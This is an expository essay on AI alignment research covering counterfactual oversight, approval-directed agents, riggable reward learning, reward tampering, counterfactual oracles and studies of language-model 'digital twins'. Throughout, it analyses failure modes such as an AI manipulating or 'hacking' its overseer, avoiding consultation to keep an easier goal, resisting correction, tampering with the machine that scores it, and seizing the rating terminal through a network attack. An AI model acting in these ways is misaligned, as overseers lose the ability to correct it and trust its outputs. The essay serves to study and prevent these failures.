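The two sets of results are compatible. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a plain fact, and a chatbot that learns to help people find one has learned the right thing. The outcome score for the loans was faulty because it rewarded the use of nationality, so learning from outcomes taught the agent to discriminate. Hindsight helps when the outcome is easier to judge correctly than the advice was. Hugh's contentment on the coast is a reliable sign if it comes from better information, but a faulty one, like the loan score, if Arthur has talked him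 into it.

### Judging one day at a time

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) suggest a way to spread the judgement over many people, most of them later versions of the same person. The report is about getting an AI to answer honestly about what it knows, such as whether somebody has tampered with a security camera. In an appendix, they assume this works and consider how the answers could guide an AI over many years. Asking how good a plan's consequences are wouldn't help, because the answer may depend on ideas nobody has yet. For example, someone today might not be able to say whether an alien form of life matters morally.

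They would ask today's person only about the next 24 hours and about whom to trust after that. Suppose the AI can lock the door tonight or leave it unlocked. Each choice leads to a different version of you tomorrow, and by questioning the AI you learn that one of them has missed a meal. You choose the version you would rather trust to make the next decision, that person chooses somebody for the following day, and so on. You can also choose another person, if you expect to die or think someone else would decide more wisely. The AI predicts all the choices after yours, since it can't consult people who don't exist yet. After many rounds, it takes the action the last person in the chain would like best.

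Under this scheme, someone in 2029 judges 2030 after years of learning, and today's person only has to start the chain well. Christiano and colleagues don't expect an AI to predict in any detail what people in the distant future will think. They argue that it can do well by keeping people safe and gathering resources and options on their behalf, because later people will almost certainly want those whatever else they want. The proposal assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy even while the AI pursues complicated plans, and that we can accept a future in which AI mostly waits for people to work out what is good.

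Christiano and colleagues would have someone in one possible future judge another by asking today's AI what would happen there. They reject the simpler scheme of asking the people in each future how pleased they are with it, because an AI might find it much easier to make people easy to please than to do something useful for them, such as earning money in a competitive economy. With a judge from a different future, the AI couldn't improve a future's score by making its inhabitants contented. In Hugh's case, the 0.9 comes from the man on the coast rating his own life, so it would no longer count in favour of the move. A Hugh from some other future would have to judge the coast, and his tastes might not match those of anyone living there. Christiano and colleagues list this among the serious complications, but think the basic idea can probably work.

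The scheme still leaves the AI with the counterfactual question, though. To predict the people in the chain, the AI has to work out how you would answer next week if it took one action now and another later. Christiano and colleagues write that "it's unclear if this is a reasonable ask". They find it plausible only because of the argument that any agent with long plans must do this anyway. Each person in the chain has an easier question to answer, but the AI has to predict thousands of answers, each from someone the previous answers helped select.

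The chain also passes on mistakes. If one day's Hugh trusts the wrong successor, that successor chooses the next, and nobody outside the chain can step in. Suppose each day has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that the chain never recovers from. Over ten years, or about 3,650 days, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 31%. If the daily chance is 1 in 1,000, the ten-year chance rises to 97%.

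Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as reasonable and more or less unavoidable. People already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they can only hope to end up wise through the same sequence of small steps. They can also be as cautious with an AI as they would be without one. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ordinary life is a safer way to reach wise conclusions. It is weaker when the AI is choosing among a huge number of possible tomorrows, because such a search can find the rare one that looks fine for a day but leads to a terrible outcome.

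Christiano and colleagues give the example of a ten-second advertisement, chosen with great skill by someone who wants the world full of paperclips. You watch it and notice nothing, and no single day afterward looks wrong, but five years later you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. You could have watched many other advertisements, with no strong preference between them, and in almost all of those other futures you think the paperclips are a bad idea. They would therefore compare the conclusions you reach across many futures that look equally good to you now, and distrust any conclusion that appears in only a few. This requires still more counterfactual answers, including some about what other people or AI systems might have done, and they say it may remain an open problem even if the AI answers every ordinary question honestly.

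Taking the average can also go wrong. Suppose an AI considers many mixtures of gases for people to breathe, and most of them slowly drive people mad without anyone noticing. Most of the answers being averaged would then come from people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions like those in which people have lived so far. They wouldn't simply trust whatever would have happened without the AI's help, since people might then have seen an advertisement from someone else.

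## Whether an AI gains by changing the person who answers

The advertiser in the paperclip example wanted to change the viewer. An AI that only pursues high ratings could come to do the same to Hugh, if changing him were an easier way to raise them than managing his affairs well. Whether the AI gains from changing him depends on which version of Hugh gives the ratings it compares.

### Four ratings

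In a discussion of approval-directed agents, the computer scientist Wei Dai said Christiano's claim that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgements was too strong. Wei Dai expected that if reading some argument would give Hugh alien values and a very high opinion of Arthur, Arthur would show it to him.

Christiano reduced the case to two actions. NULL does nothing, and HACK takes over Hugh's mind. Hugh and the hacked Hugh can each rate both actions, which makes four ratings. Christiano gave no values for them, so the ones here are invented.

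| | Rating of NULL | Rating of HACK |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after the hack | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An agent that compares results considers the rating it would get after taking each action. If it does nothing, Hugh stays as he is and rates that 0.8. If it hacks, Hugh changes and rates that 1.0, so the agent hacks. Christiano's example of such an agent was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward maximiser, limited to planning one step ahead.

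Arthur works differently in the version of the proposal that learns from examples, where the same later Hugh rates every option. Arthur doesn't know whether that will be the hacked Hugh, so it averages over the two. If p is the probability it gives to the hack, then

expected rating of NULL = 0.8(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.8 − 0.7p

expected rating of HACK = 0.1(1 − p) + 1.0p = 0.1 + 0.9p

HACK comes out ahead when p is above 0.7/1.6, or 0.4375. (The formula in Christiano's post attaches the probability of a hack to the unhacked Hugh's ratings, and the probability of no hack to the hacked Hugh's. This looks like a slip. With these numbers it would have Arthur hack when p is *below* 0.5625, yet Christiano goes on to say that Arthur hacks if p is high enough.)

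Either belief can then be self-fulfilling. If Arthur is sure it won't hack Hugh, it compares 0.8 with 0.1 and leaves him alone. If it is sure it will, it compares 0.1 with 1.0 and hacks him. The four ratings don't determine which happens, and Christiano thought lower-level parts of the agent would have to determine it. This is better than AIXI, which hacks regardless of what it believes, but Hugh's safety still depends on Arthur's initial guess about itself.

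Another of Christiano's examples shows more clearly what the averaging achieves. Suppose action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but he always rates another action, Y, 0.1 higher than X. If he would normally give X 0.5 and Y 0.6, an agent that compares results expects 0.7 from X and 0.6 from Y, so it picks X. Arthur picks Y, because Hugh rates Y 0.1 higher than X whether or not his ratings have been raised. Arthur therefore gains nothing by raising all of Hugh's ratings. Only a change in how Hugh ranks the options, like the one the hack produces, can affect what Arthur does.

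Christiano put more weight on two other protections. One is to keep each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. Wei Dai had pointed out that a small action might still be enough, such as a network attack that cuts off the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings and gives the agent time to capture it. The other protection is to define approval by how Hugh would rate an action if it didn't happen. Both ratings then come from the top row of the table, and Arthur chooses NULL by 0.8 to 0.1, whatever it believes about p. Christiano conceded that Arthur might still manipulate Hugh if Hugh approved of that, or if an outsider displaced Hugh and gave high ratings to whatever had helped them do it.

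Rating an action as if it hadn't happened removes only that action's effect. Suppose Arthur mentions the coast every morning, and each mention makes Hugh slightly more eager to move. By the hundredth morning, Hugh has already heard ninety-nine mentions when he rates Arthur's next step. Arthur had no reason to aim for this change in Hugh, but the ratings don't correct for it. To get Hugh's opinion free of its own influence, Arthur would have to imagine that it had done nothing since it started work.

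### Learning a goal and choosing one

The theory of Armstrong and colleagues covers this larger supposition. They study an agent that has to find out what its goal is while already pursuing it. A history, h, lists everything the agent did and observed from start to finish. A reward function, R, gives each history a score, and so represents one possible goal. The reward learning process, ρ, gives each possible goal a probability once the history is complete:

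P(R | h, ρ)

The agent then looks for the course of action with the highest expected score under whichever goal it will have learned by the end. If its actions affect which goal it learns, it may score highest by making sure it learns one that is easy to achieve.

The main example is a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer. Banking is the easier goal and earns 10, while medicine earns 1. The learning process stays the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

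Suppose the parents are certain to agree, with an even chance of "banker" or "doctor". Asking either of them then reveals a fact that was settled beforehand, so the process is uninfluenceable. If μ stands for a way the world might be, we can write it as

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds. The child's actions affect what it finds out about the world, which is P(μ | h). They have no effect on which goal goes with which world.

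Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a process like this riggable, meaning that the agent's actions affect the goal it can expect to learn, averaged over everything that might happen. The child learns nothing by asking, since it already knows what both parents will say.

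A process can be unriggable and still open to influence. Suppose each parent's answer is an independent toss of a fair coin. The child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so it can't make that answer more likely by choosing whom to ask. But if the tosses come out so that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal still depends on whom it asks, and no fact about the world determines it. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a summary of the theory, connects unriggability with the rule that evidence can't be expected to shift a belief in a particular direction.

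An agent can gain by changing its goal even when the process that sets the goal is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the goal, so that it wants the other side to win. White and black each still have a 50% chance of being the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the goal anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong also describes a robot that expects its owner to choose between tidying and cooking with equal probability. The robot might toss a coin and set its own goal immediately, because it could then start work without waiting for the owner's decision.

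Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the model allows enough possible worlds, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected goals. In the example of the parents who toss coins, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* replaces the four possible pairs of answers with two worlds. In each world, the child would hear the same answer from either parent. The probabilities of the child's possible histories stay the same.

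The match breaks down if the child learns something the model left out, for example by overhearing that the father would say "doctor". In the two-world version, this also settles the mother's answer. With independent coins, she may still say "banker", so the child now has a reason to ask her, and the process has become riggable. The converse is also only partly reassuring, because the counterpart leads to the same behaviour as the original. The chess player must therefore have an uninfluenceable counterpart that also reverses its goal, so an agent can have the wrong goal even when it can't influence that goal.

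Worse, a riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse for every goal. Suppose the child who knows that the parents will disagree loses 1 point by asking the mother, whatever the career. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. But asking the father would have scored 1 point more for either career (10 rather than 9 for a banker, and 1 rather than 0 for a doctor). The child gives up that point because asking the mother leads to the goal that is easier to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that for every riggable process there is some relabelling of the goals under which the agent does.

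Arthur would do the same if it spent part of Hugh's savings on persuading him to move. Hugh would rather have kept the money whether he wants the shop or the sea.

### What the mother would have said

Armstrong and colleagues have a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, which generalises the envelope that people would have filled in if they had never switched on the AI. The designers pick a default policy, π, which is a fixed rule for how the agent might behave. For each possible world, the agent works out what would have happened if it had followed π, and which goal it would then have learned:

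P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

The sum runs over all possible histories. The agent's actual conduct doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so it has no effect on the goal. The agent can pursue that goal however it likes and need not follow π. Of Armstrong's types of counterfactual, this is the causal one, because it sets the policy from outside.

The researchers tested the method on a grid of twelve squares. Each parent has a square, and the agent learns its goal from the first parent it visits. One square holds money, worth 10 to a banker, and another holds a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn lowers the score by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody keeps a goal that is half banker and half doctor. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the agent that uses it pursues the goal she would have named. The table shows how each agent scores on that goal.

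| What the parents would say | Agent that learns from whichever parent it asks first | Agent that learns from what the mother would have said |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Takes the money without asking: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and obeys him: 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys her: 5.0 |

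In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say but still has to walk over and hear it, because only an answer it has received can change its goal. The second case is more troubling for a would-be overseer. The agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", and that hearing this would leave it with a goal worth at most 1. If it never asks, its goal stays half banker, and under that goal the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, so it avoids asking. Arthur could likewise avoid consulting Hugh when it expects an answer that would make its work harder.

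In the last case, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is nearer. By its own measure it averages 5.2, slightly more than the other agent. But half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, and the agent then scores −0.3 by her standard, so its true average is (5.2 − 0.3)/2 = 2.45.

The gaps in the scores depend on the assumption that the mother is right. If the designers had picked the father's answer as the standard and a walk to the father as the default, the best agent in the first case would have taken the stethoscope. The method stops the agent from setting its own goal through its choice of whom to ask, but the designers still choose the goal when they pick the default.

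### Rocks and diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares several designs in another small grid. The agent earns points by pushing objects into a goal area, and two settings determine whether rocks and diamonds add or subtract points. The intended task is to gather diamonds, but the settings at first reward rocks. A user on one square corrects the settings if the agent visits, and the agent can also change them itself.

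An ordinary agent makes both settings positive and collects everything. In the solution that Byrnes took from Demski, the agent scores every plan by its current settings. If it foresees that visiting the user would change what it does later, it stays away and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though its goal will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds. So an AI that judges every plan by how Hugh would answer today may have a reason to stop him from changing his mind, or to avoid hearing that he has.

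The other designs treat the goal as something to find out. In what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the agent treats the user's wishes as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it, much as Christiano had recommended to Armstrong. The agent visits the user as soon as it can. The weakness of this design is that the agent never observes the wishes themselves, so it can't learn from experience how the user's words relate to them. The designers have to specify that relation, usually by assuming that people act more or less sensibly in pursuit of what they want. A manipulated person's words may not fit that assumption.

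Their counterfactual agent uses a fixed default instead. If the default is to go to the user and stay there, the agent predicts that the user would have changed the settings to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It only needs to predict what the user would do, which it can learn by watching. But this works only if the user's behaviour has the same causes in the real world as in the imagined one where the agent follows the default.

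Everitt and colleagues show that the only reason such an agent can have to influence its actual settings is to make them more informative about what they would have been under the default. Even this could lead to harm, and they give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more. The result requires that the settings affect the world only through the agent's own actions, that they carry no information about how the world will develop, and that the agent's goal concern the state of the world rather than the settings.

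Hugh's opinions don't satisfy the first of these conditions, because Hugh acts on them. Suppose Arthur pursues what Hugh would have said without it, which is to keep the shop, but the real Hugh now wants to sell. He may sell the shop himself or switch Arthur off. Changing Hugh's mind wouldn't change Arthur's goal, but it would remove an obstacle to that goal, so Arthur still gains by talking him out of the sale.

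### What the words would have meant

Armstrong applies the same idea to goals stated in ordinary language. In *Counterfactual do-what-I-mean*, he imagines telling an AI to "increase human happiness". An AI that works out what this means while already pursuing the goal could benefit from settling on a convenient meaning. He proposes that it instead follow whatever meaning would have been found by a pure learning algorithm, whose only aim is to learn what the words mean.

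He lists some difficulties himself. The learning algorithm has to perform well, it mustn't change how people understand the words, and it mustn't assume that simpler interpretations are always better. People also don't yet know what such words mean in unfamiliar circumstances, so the algorithm would have to go beyond what they could tell it.

Jessica Taylor objected that the proposal conflates two hard problems. The first is defining exactly what "what we mean" refers to, for which Christiano already had a proposal, and the second is building an AI that can estimate the answer with limited computing power. She thought that once designers could solve the second problem, it would be little harder to build an AI that acted on the estimate. Armstrong replied that his idea was very similar to Christiano's but didn't need such an ideal setup. Taylor still didn't see the motivation, and asked whether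 he hoped that a learning algorithm's conclusions in a hypothetical situation would be easier to predict than those of people who had thought for a very long time.

It is hard to see why these answers would be easy to predict. The child only has to predict one word from its mother, but an AI might have to predict years of conversation between people and a program that nobody ever ran to find out what "happiness" would have come to mean. Armstrong can claim that a default policy improves the AI's incentives, since the AI has no reason to push people towards the easier meaning. Taylor's objection doesn't refute that claim, but it does show that a default policy doesn't help the AI estimate the answer.

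A suggestion in another discussion of Armstrong's work was to treat the meaning of a word like "chocolate" as settled before the AI began, like the envelope from an hour ago. If a word's meaning is still partly open, the AI could act on its best estimate and separately learn how its users want it to handle the gaps, including whether to find out more.

### The price of a fixed default

Two obvious defaults are that the AI does nothing and that it only learns. Both have a drawback. If the default is inaction, the answer is free of the AI's influence, but it comes from an overseer who has lived without the AI's help. Arthur asks what Hugh would say next year if he had never had Arthur. Suppose that after a year of running the shop alone, Hugh would be worn out and would rate keeping it 0.2 and selling it 0.7. Arthur therefore sells. But the real Hugh, who has had Arthur to do the work, would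 have rated keeping the shop 0.6, and he rates selling it and staying where he is only 0.5.

The designers could have the Hugh without an Arthur hear a description of the real situation and rate that situation. He would then be judging a life he hadn't lived, as today's Hugh does when he rates the move to the coast. The longer Arthur has been at work, the more it would have to explain to him.

A default of pure learning keeps the imagined Hugh better informed but brings back some of the influence. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decades of psychology to argue that asking people about their preferences helps form those preferences. A year of questions about the coast would probably give Hugh views about it that he wouldn't otherwise have had. The designers have to decide how much of this influence to accept, and once they have, the agent's actions can't affect that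 decision.

A fixed default can also lead an AI to ignore real corrections. Everitt and colleagues warn that their counterfactual agent may do this when the user wouldn't have made the correction under the default. Suppose Arthur books Hugh a medical check-up, which reveals a heart condition, and Hugh asks Arthur to sell the shop. If Arthur had done nothing, Hugh wouldn't have known about his heart and wouldn't have asked. If Arthur goes strictly by what Hugh would have said in that case, it keeps the shop open.

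An AI may still change the person even when it can't influence its own goal. The natural shifts standard of Carroll and colleagues uses a fixed default of inaction. Without the AI, Derek would have gone on longing to be a poet, so an AI that follows this standard will still coax him into a life he comes to hate. The change in him is a side effect of giving him what he would have wanted without the AI. The AI doesn't change him to get an easier goal, because his changed tastes don't affect the goal.

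Carroll and colleagues also use the default of inaction to define influence. On their definition, an AI influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the states of mind the person will pass through from what they would have been had it done nothing. The definition is precise, but it counts both a year of propaganda and the relief Hugh feels when someone else does the accounts as influence. Kanwal and Tran likewise propose limiting how far an AI may move people's preferences from the course they would take under a baseline policy, and say the right baseline depends on the context. Their paper is a conceptual framework and doesn't test the proposal on people. Everitt and colleagues relied on proofs and worked examples, and named practical algorithms and experiments as the next step.

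Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. The designers of an uninfluenceable process therefore have to get a great deal right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as "a parent". Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to correct.

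Everitt and colleagues describe one such compromise. The AI learns from the default but plans as though nobody will ever alter the learning process, so it has no reason to prevent people from altering it. If the default starts to give bad answers, as it did after the check-up, Hugh can switch to a process that follows his current wishes, though Arthur would then also follow any wishes that its own earlier conduct had shaped.

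## Whether a predicted answer can be checked

A fixed default determines whose answer Arthur should follow, but Arthur still has to predict that answer. If the prediction is wrong, nobody may ever find out, because Arthur gets results only for the plan it carried out.

### What random consultation checks

The coin-flip procedure produces real answers to compare with predictions, as long as the question is what someone would say if asked. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, on Arbital, Christiano explains that trained systems often go wrong after release because the world has changed, or because the training examples contained a coincidence that doesn't hold elsewhere. For example, Hugh may have approved every large order in the training data only because they all came in summer, when the shop was busy. In both cases, the labelled examples differ from the ones the system meets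 in use. Choosing cases to label at random after the system has decided removes any difference it could notice, so if it behaves well on the labelled cases, it must behave well on the others too.

Christiano expects less demanding measures to be enough in practice. He would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose the cases.

How useful the guarantee is depends on the number of answers. Suppose people check a random 100 of ten million predictions and find no serious mistakes. If 3% of all the predictions were seriously wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. So nearly 300,000 predictions could still be seriously wrong.

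Small errors can also add up. Suppose Hugh has a 1% chance of raising an important objection in each round of questions. "No objection" is then the best single guess every time. But over 100 independent rounds, the real Hugh has a 63% chance of objecting at least once, while a simulated Hugh who always gives the most likely answer never objects. Arthur can avoid this by keeping the 1% in its forecasts instead of rounding it down to zero.

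### Keeping the prediction away from the answer

A prediction can also look accurate because it influenced the answer. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai discusses this problem for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. If everyone trusts an oracle that says a company's shares will fall by the evening, people will sell and the shares will fall.

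In Wei Dai's account, an automated program must train the oracle by measuring how far its output is from the correct answer. The oracle's output must not influence whoever produces that answer. The oracle must never stop learning, and it must learn from randomly selected cases. In Hugh's case, Arthur would have to record its forecast before Hugh answers and keep it hidden from him until then. If Hugh hears that Arthur expects him to say 0.4, he may say 0.4 to be agreeable, and the forecast will look perfect.

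Wei Dai at first thought that an oracle trained like this couldn't cheat, but changed his mind after the researcher Alex Turner pointed out that it might tamper with the physical machine that computes the score. An oracle whose goal is to make its output match the answer might even try to change the answer. The designers need an oracle that tries to be accurate while acting as if it had no influence on the answer, even when it does. Wei Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Random checks can't distinguish it from an oracle that would cheat if it could, because the two behave identically until there is an opportunity to cheat.

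A commenter added a problem that arises when several people have oracles. Suppose two firms each withhold their oracle's forecasts at different random times. While one firm withholds its forecasts, the other's still move the market, so each oracle learns from outcomes that the other has influenced. Similarly, if Hugh has a second AI that advises him about his health, his answers will reflect its advice even in weeks when Arthur says nothing.

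### Plans that nobody carried out

Random consultation can only sample situations that Arthur's decisions have produced. If Arthur always keeps thriving shops, nobody will consult an owner who has lost one.

Making Arthur depart from its preferred action at random in 1% of steps helps only a little, because it would depart twice in a row in only one of every 10,000 two-step plans. If the system also consults someone at Christiano's rate of 0.001%, a person judges a two-step departure once in a billion plans. A thousand copies of Arthur, each completing one two-step plan a year, would take a million years on average to produce one such judgement.

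Consulting someone after every double departure would reduce the wait for a double departure of any kind to ten years, but the wait for a particular one would be longer. If each step has ten options and the 1% is spread evenly over the nine that Arthur didn't prefer, a particular pair of unusual steps occurs once in 810,000 runs, so the thousand shops would wait 810 years for it.

These rare cases may also be unrepresentative, because people react to the rarity itself. *humans get different counterfactuals* gives the example of an AI that was almost certain to be switched on but wasn't. People might decide that all their models are wrong, or feel embarrassed and switch it on anyway. Hugh might likewise decide that Arthur is broken and rate it accordingly.

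Statisticians call the condition that is missing here overlap, or positivity. It requires every action under comparison to have some chance of being taken in every kind of situation:

P(A = a | X = x) > 0

Here A is the action and X describes the situation. When overlap holds, an owner whose shop Arthur sold at random can represent similar owners whose shops it kept. One common method weights each case by one over its probability, so a double departure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 counts 10,000 times, and one unusual owner can greatly change the estimate.

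When overlap fails, more data of the same kind won't help. Suppose that in one model Hugh loves company and would find plenty of it on the coast, while in another he loves this particular shop. Both models fit every rating he has given as a shopkeeper, but they predict 0.9 and 0.2 for the move. To choose between them, Arthur has to assume something, perhaps that Hugh resembles other shopkeepers who have retired. That assumption may well be sensible, but Arthur's success in predicting Hugh's views on stock orders is poor evidence for it.

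The designers can check predictions of present verdicts by having Hugh rate a random sample of plan descriptions, instead of randomising Arthur's actions. His ratings test Arthur's predictions across all the plans it might consider.

### How well language models predict particular people

When nobody can collect answers, Arthur has to extrapolate from what it knows about Hugh. The most direct evidence on how well machines do this comes from "digital twins", language models set up to answer as a particular person would.

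Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They simulated 1,052 American adults, each of whom gave an AI a two-hour interview, completed surveys, and answered the same test questions again two weeks later. In the original study, the simulations predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of attitudes, about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers. A 2026 revision, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, includes figures that help interpret this kind of ratio.

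| Source of the predicted answer | Exact matches on 150 survey questions |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation reaches 92% of people's own consistency, while giving everybody the most common answer reaches 75%. The simulation therefore closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and 100%. This substantial gain seems to come from information about the individual. In a subsample of 200 people, the simulation agreed with the person on 73% of questions and with a simulation given no information about that person on 64%.

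Park and colleagues removed test questions that substantially overlapped with the interview or with other survey questions. Even so, they estimate that about one question in ten was answered in the interviews, and that the answers to another four in ten could be inferred from them. Personal information didn't help predict people's choices in five economic games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28.

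In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins on less familiar questions. They built the twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or accept hiring by algorithm. They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.833.

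The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. Peng and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which measures how well the twins predict who will give higher answers than others. It averaged 0.197 for the full twins and 0.145 for the demographic twins. The full twins were therefore somewhat better than the demographic twins at ranking people but hardly better at predicting any one person's answer.

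Some apparent successes may come from the model's memory of published research. For example, the twins strongly showed the default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but failed to reproduce it in a new one. The main results used GPT-4.1, and the later models the researchers tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. Models have improved since then, so the correlation may be higher now.

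Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, report a much higher correlation for 500 participants in a long-running German household survey. Their best twins reached a correlation of 0.590 and an accuracy of 78.8% on the same closeness measure. But the 183 test questions came from the same survey as the twins' information, so that information probably included answers to related questions about the same job or household.

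| Study | What the simulations had to predict | New to the person? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Attitudes in a standard survey | No | 72.8% exact matches |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Held-out questions from the same survey | No | Correlation of 0.590 |
| Park and colleagues | Choices in economic games | Partly, but the games are well known | No better than the average choice |
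| Park and colleagues | Effects in five published experiments | Partly, but the experiments are published | Effects ranked well, but too large by a median factor of 4.9 |
| Peng and colleagues | Answers in 19 new studies | Mostly | Correlation of 0.197 |

The two rows with the clearest success at the individual level both concern familiar kinds of survey questions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that when models used people's writing to fill in personality questionnaires for them, the models often kept average error low by staying close to what people in general would answer. GPT-4 was a partial exception. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) also cautions that a simulated person can sound plausible and still get the real person's answers wrong.

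These studies also tested something easier than Arthur's forecast, namely what people would say now, in a survey or an experiment. None of them checked what people said a year after moving to the coast.

### Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone

A model predicting what Hugh would say if Arthur sold a thriving shop has to change who owns the shop without changing Hugh's past. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that language models tend to change more than the question specifies. In the 2025 revision of their paper, they had GPT-4o mini play a customer looking at one of 40 supermarket products, at prices from zero to twice the usual amount. When they raised the price, the model also gave a longer time until the product expired and higher prices for both a competing product and the customer's last purchase of the same product, even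 though today's price can't change what the customer paid in the past.

The predicted purchases were wrong too. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, fewer people wanted to buy as the price rose. The simulated customers were most willing to buy at mid-range prices rather than low ones.

Gui and Toubia trace this to the difference between conditioning and intervention. "The product is priced at $8" could mean that a shop happens to charge $8, which is evidence about the shop, or that an experimenter has set the price to $8. The prompt is the same for both questions but the correct answers differ, so however capable the model is, its answer can be correct for only one of them.

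Putting more background facts in the prompt does not reliably fix the problem. Demographic details about the customers helped, but when the prompt fixed the price of a competing drink, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers are often less attentive, and mentioning the other price probably gave it too much weight. In another test, Gui and Toubia increased the number of personal details from 14 to 30, and the error first fell and then rose.

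Telling the model about the experiment, including that the price was drawn at random, reduced the error for every model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. By the same reasoning, a prompt about Hugh should say that the sale is hypothetical and is not evidence about the takings.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, found a similar problem in simulated conversations. They had a model simulate a reader of a given age and sex, who talked with an AI agent that either praised or criticised a book. Afterwards they asked the simulated reader about things the conversation couldn't have changed, such as race and citizenship. The answers differed between the two conditions, and the size of the difference varied a lot between models. The model had in effect invented different people for the two conversations, so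 any difference in their opinions was partly a difference between readers.

They measure this drift with the total variation distance between the two sets of answers:

½ Σ |P(z | praise) − P(z | criticism)|

The sum runs over the possible answers z. Designers could use the same check on a simulated Hugh, without actually selling the shop, by asking him under each plan whether he grew up by the sea. If 30% of simulated Hughs say yes when Arthur keeps the shop and 55% say yes when it moves him to the coast, the distance is 0.25. It should be close to zero, so the model has evidently simulated a different man under the second plan.

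Lin and colleagues often reduced the drift by adding fixed details directly relevant to the question. General facts such as income and education sometimes made it worse. A low score is only weak reassurance, since the model may have changed something nobody thought to ask about.

### Tests that would tell more

The most informative test would use decisions small enough to make at random. Suppose copies of Arthur manage 400 shops whose owners have agreed to take part. In each shop, a fair coin toss determines whether to change the opening hours this month, and another determines whether to change a supplier next month. Each of the four possible sequences will then occur in about 100 shops, so similar shops can be compared across sequences. Before the first toss, Arthur forecasts how each owner would rate each sequence after living with it, and seals the forecasts so that neither the owners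 nor the interviewers see them. After two months, the owners rate the sequence they lived with.

The designers can check only one of the four forecasts for each owner. But since coin flips determined which one, the forecasts they check are a fair sample of all the forecasts. They can also test whether Arthur is right about the difference between two sequences, which matters more to a planner than the exact ratings. If owners' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, comparing two groups of 100 gives the average difference to within about 0.07, so the designers would usually detect a real difference of 0.1.

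Arthur's forecasts should have to beat simple alternatives, such as giving every owner the average rating or using only their age and income. In *human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano suggests a test in which researchers record the circumstances of a decision, have someone deliberate about it at length, and see whether an AI or another person better predicted the conclusion. He thinks the objection to automated decisions would become substantially weaker if the AI predicted better. His test covers only present verdicts, whereas the owners give their ratings after two months.

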